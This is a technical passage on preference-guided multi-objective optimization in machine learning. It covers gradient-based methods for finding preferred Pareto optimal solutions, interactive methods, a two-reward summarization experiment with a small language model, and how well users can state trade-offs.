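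The *Pareto manifold* is the set of pairs $(x,\lambda)$ for which the $\lambda$-weighted gradients at $x$ sum to zero. It is smooth even where the Pareto set is not, because points with the same $x$ but different $\lambda$ stay separate in the manifold and merge in the Pareto set. With the objectives $x^2$, $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-2)^2$, the weights $(0,1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ both give $x=1$, but each forms a different point of the manifold.

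To see how the solution moves when the weights change, start from the stationarity condition $\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla f_i(x)=0$ and change the weights by a small $\Delta\lambda$. The condition must still hold at the new solution, so to first order

$$H\,\Delta x+\sum_i\Delta\lambda_i\nabla f_i(x)=0,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta x=-H^{-1}\sum_i\Delta\lambda_i\nabla f_i(x),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the weighted sum. For the two parabolas, raising the weight on $x^2$ by 0.1 moves the solution 0.2 to the left.

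A solution is *preference stationary* if no permitted change of weights lowers $f_0$ to first order. To find one, Roy and colleagues use the formula for $\Delta x$ to build an upper bound on $f_0(x^*(\lambda))$ that is quadratic in the weights. They minimize this bound to get new weights, approximately minimize the weighted sum with those weights, and repeat. Reaching a tolerance of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The method needs second derivatives and strongly convex objectives, so its guarantee does not cover neural networks.

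#### Why first derivatives are not enough

Roy and colleagues prove that no test based only on gradients can work, although one would be useful because second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large model. The following two problems, which both have the preference function $f_0=x_1^2+(x_2-1)^2$, show why no such test can work.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $(x_1+x_2+1)^2+x_2^2$ | $(x_1+1)^2+(x_2+1)^2$ |
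| $f_2$ | $(x_1+x_2-1)^2+x_2^2$ | $(x_1-1)^2+(x_2-1)^2$ |
| Gradients at the origin | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) |
| Pareto set | segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) | segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) |
| Best Pareto optimal point | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The origin is Pareto optimal and has the same three gradients in both problems, but it is the preferred solution only in Problem A. A test that uses only the gradients at one point must give the same result at the origin in both problems, so it either rejects the preferred solution to Problem A or accepts a worse one in Problem B.

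The general theorem applies when exactly one set of weights makes the objectives' gradients cancel and the gradient of $f_0$ is not a combination of them. For any such gradients, there is a problem whose preferred solution has those gradients. A test that uses only gradients and never rejects a preferred solution must therefore accept every point that meets these conditions, so it is useless for telling Pareto optimal solutions apart.

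#### Two first-order methods

*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* nevertheless uses only gradients. Far from stationarity, its update follows the gradient of the preference function as closely as it can while lowering every objective at a minimum rate proportional to the squared stationarity gap. Once the squared gap falls below a tolerance, the method drops this requirement and minimizes the preference function until the gap grows again.

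Every objective improves until the run first gets within the tolerance, which is useful when no task is allowed to get worse. But Roy and colleagues use Problem A to show that the method can miss the preferred solution. As the tolerance shrinks, the method's final point approaches (1, 0). The preference function equals 2 there, compared with 1 at the origin, and no point in the Pareto set has a higher value.

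*ParetoM3* (Tang and Lu, 2026) also uses only gradients, but avoids the impossibility result by using more than one point. It minimizes $f_0(x)+\rho\,u_0(x)$, where $\rho$ is a large penalty and $u_0(x)$ is Yin's measure, the largest improvement over $x$ that any other model achieves on all objectives at once. The algorithm updates the model $x$, a second model $y$ and a set of weights together, so it trains a second copy of the model to check whether the first could be better.

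With a large enough penalty, the result is approximately weakly Pareto optimal even for some non-convex objectives. This guarantee is stronger than stationarity, mostly because it assumes that wherever a weighted sum of the objectives has a nearly zero gradient, its value is close to its global minimum. This assumption excludes exactly the bad local optima that are stationary but not optimal. The example with two valleys per objective violates it at $x=6$.

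In a test with two non-convex objectives and 20 parameters, Tang and Lu's method was the only one of five that consistently reached the preferred solution. The other four included exact Pareto search and the method from *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*.

### During the search: interactive methods

Interactive methods let the user state preferences during the search, so they don't require a complete preference at the start or a complete front at the end. On the parabolas, the search might start at $x=1$, with losses (1, 1). The user says that the first loss is too high and the second could rise a little. The next solution is $x=0.5$, with losses (0.25, 2.25). The user finds the second loss too high, so the search continues between $x=0.5$ and $x=1$. People may find it easier to judge actual solutions like these than abstract weights.

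Interactive methods are difficult to use in deep learning because of the time between questions. Celik and colleagues describe them as demanding in this setting, although they count training language models from human feedback as an example. If every round needs a new training run of 156 hours, as in the driving experiments of Yang and colleagues, ten rounds take 65 days.

A network that takes preferences as input could remove most of this delay, because the user could change the preference vector and see new predictions at once. But the user would be searching only among the solutions that the network produces, and some of these may be dominated, as on FairFace. Comparing the network's solutions with each other would reveal some of the dominated ones, but not those dominated only by a solution from a different network.

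### A language model with two rewards

Jiang and colleagues applied SURF to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model they trained to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the facts. A penalty kept the trained model's outputs close to those of the original model.

For each weighting of the two rewards, they trained a small set of added parameters with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and left the rest of the model frozen. After a shared warm start of 10 epochs, they trained each model for 12 more epochs, both for SURF and for evenly spaced weights. A third method, reward soup, averages the parameters of models trained on the separate rewards. The *variation in the gaps* is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

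| Measure | Reward soup | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated area (higher is better) | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in the gaps | 1.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 161 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The most convincing result is that the gaps vary less. The difference in area between SURF and evenly spaced weights is smaller than the standard deviation of either, and the last ratio for SURF has a standard deviation of 5.35. These deviations come from ten batches of 64 prompts, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

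In this experiment, SURF rather than a user set the preference vector, using weights meant to spread the models out. The researchers chose the reward models and the strength of the penalty. Someone deploying a summarizer would still have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for quality.

Tang and Lu made that decision in advance, giving equal priority to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, when they trained a related model. With their method, the model correctly answered 60.4% of the GSM8K problems and 36.2% of the MathQA problems. A weighted sum gave 58.9% and 34.9%, and models trained on each dataset separately scored 60.2% and 37.6%.

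### The cost of adding objectives

With two objectives, the complaint about wasted work is weak. Eleven weightings cover the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a user can see all the results on one graph. The number of weightings grows quickly with more objectives, as the second column of the table shows. The third column gives the fewest yes-or-no answers that could single out one weighting, since each answer can at best halve the candidates.

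| Objectives | Weight vectors in steps of 0.1 | Fewest yes-or-no answers | Solutions needed to halve the SURFACE error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 | 66 | 7 | 2 times as many |
| 6 | 3,003 | 12 | 5.7 times as many |
| 11 | 184,756 | 18 | 32 times as many |

The last column comes from the theory of SURFACE, which gives an upper bound of order $N^{-2/(M-1)}$ on the error remaining with $N$ solutions and $M$ objectives. The errors that Jiang and colleagues measured with three and six objectives fell at about the predicted rates. Mahapatra and Rajan similarly criticize an earlier method that divides the front into regions, because the number of regions it needs grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

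Preference-conditioned networks weaken the argument about training time, since one run can serve any number of preference vectors, but they don't make thousands of solutions easier to inspect. The third column suggests that a few well-chosen questions could replace most of the inspection. Real users would need to answer more than the minimum number of questions, because few questions split the candidates evenly and people sometimes contradict themselves.

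### How reliably people can state trade-offs

The a priori methods work well only if the preference vector reflects what the user wants, and the experiments on these methods do not test whether it does. Tang and Lu used three evenly spaced vectors for image classification and ten random ones for predicting river flow. These experiments measure only how closely an algorithm follows a given vector.

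It is doubtful that people can choose the numbers without seeing their effects. The same vector means different things in different methods. Suppose a user in the parabola example gives the first objective a priority of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

| How the method reads (0.8, 0.2) | Chosen $x$ | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a sum | 0.40 | (0.16, 2.56) |
| Priorities that define a ray | 0.67 | (0.44, 1.78) |
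| 80% of the way along the front toward the best $f_1$ | 0.35 | (0.13, 2.71) |

The ray gives a first loss almost three times as large as the weighted sum does. If the second loss is multiplied by 4, both methods choose $x=1$, where the two losses are equal in their original units despite the stated priority of 0.8. A user would have to know the method and the scales of the losses to predict these results, but could look at the resulting models without knowing either.

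A direct test would ask people for a preference vector, show them the front, and record how often they keep their original choice. The experiments with MOSEL, SURF and ParetoM3 did not do this. They also did not test the opposite claim, that people choose well once they see the options. That claim is plausible when someone compares two losses on a graph, but much less certain when they compare hundreds of models on eleven losses each.
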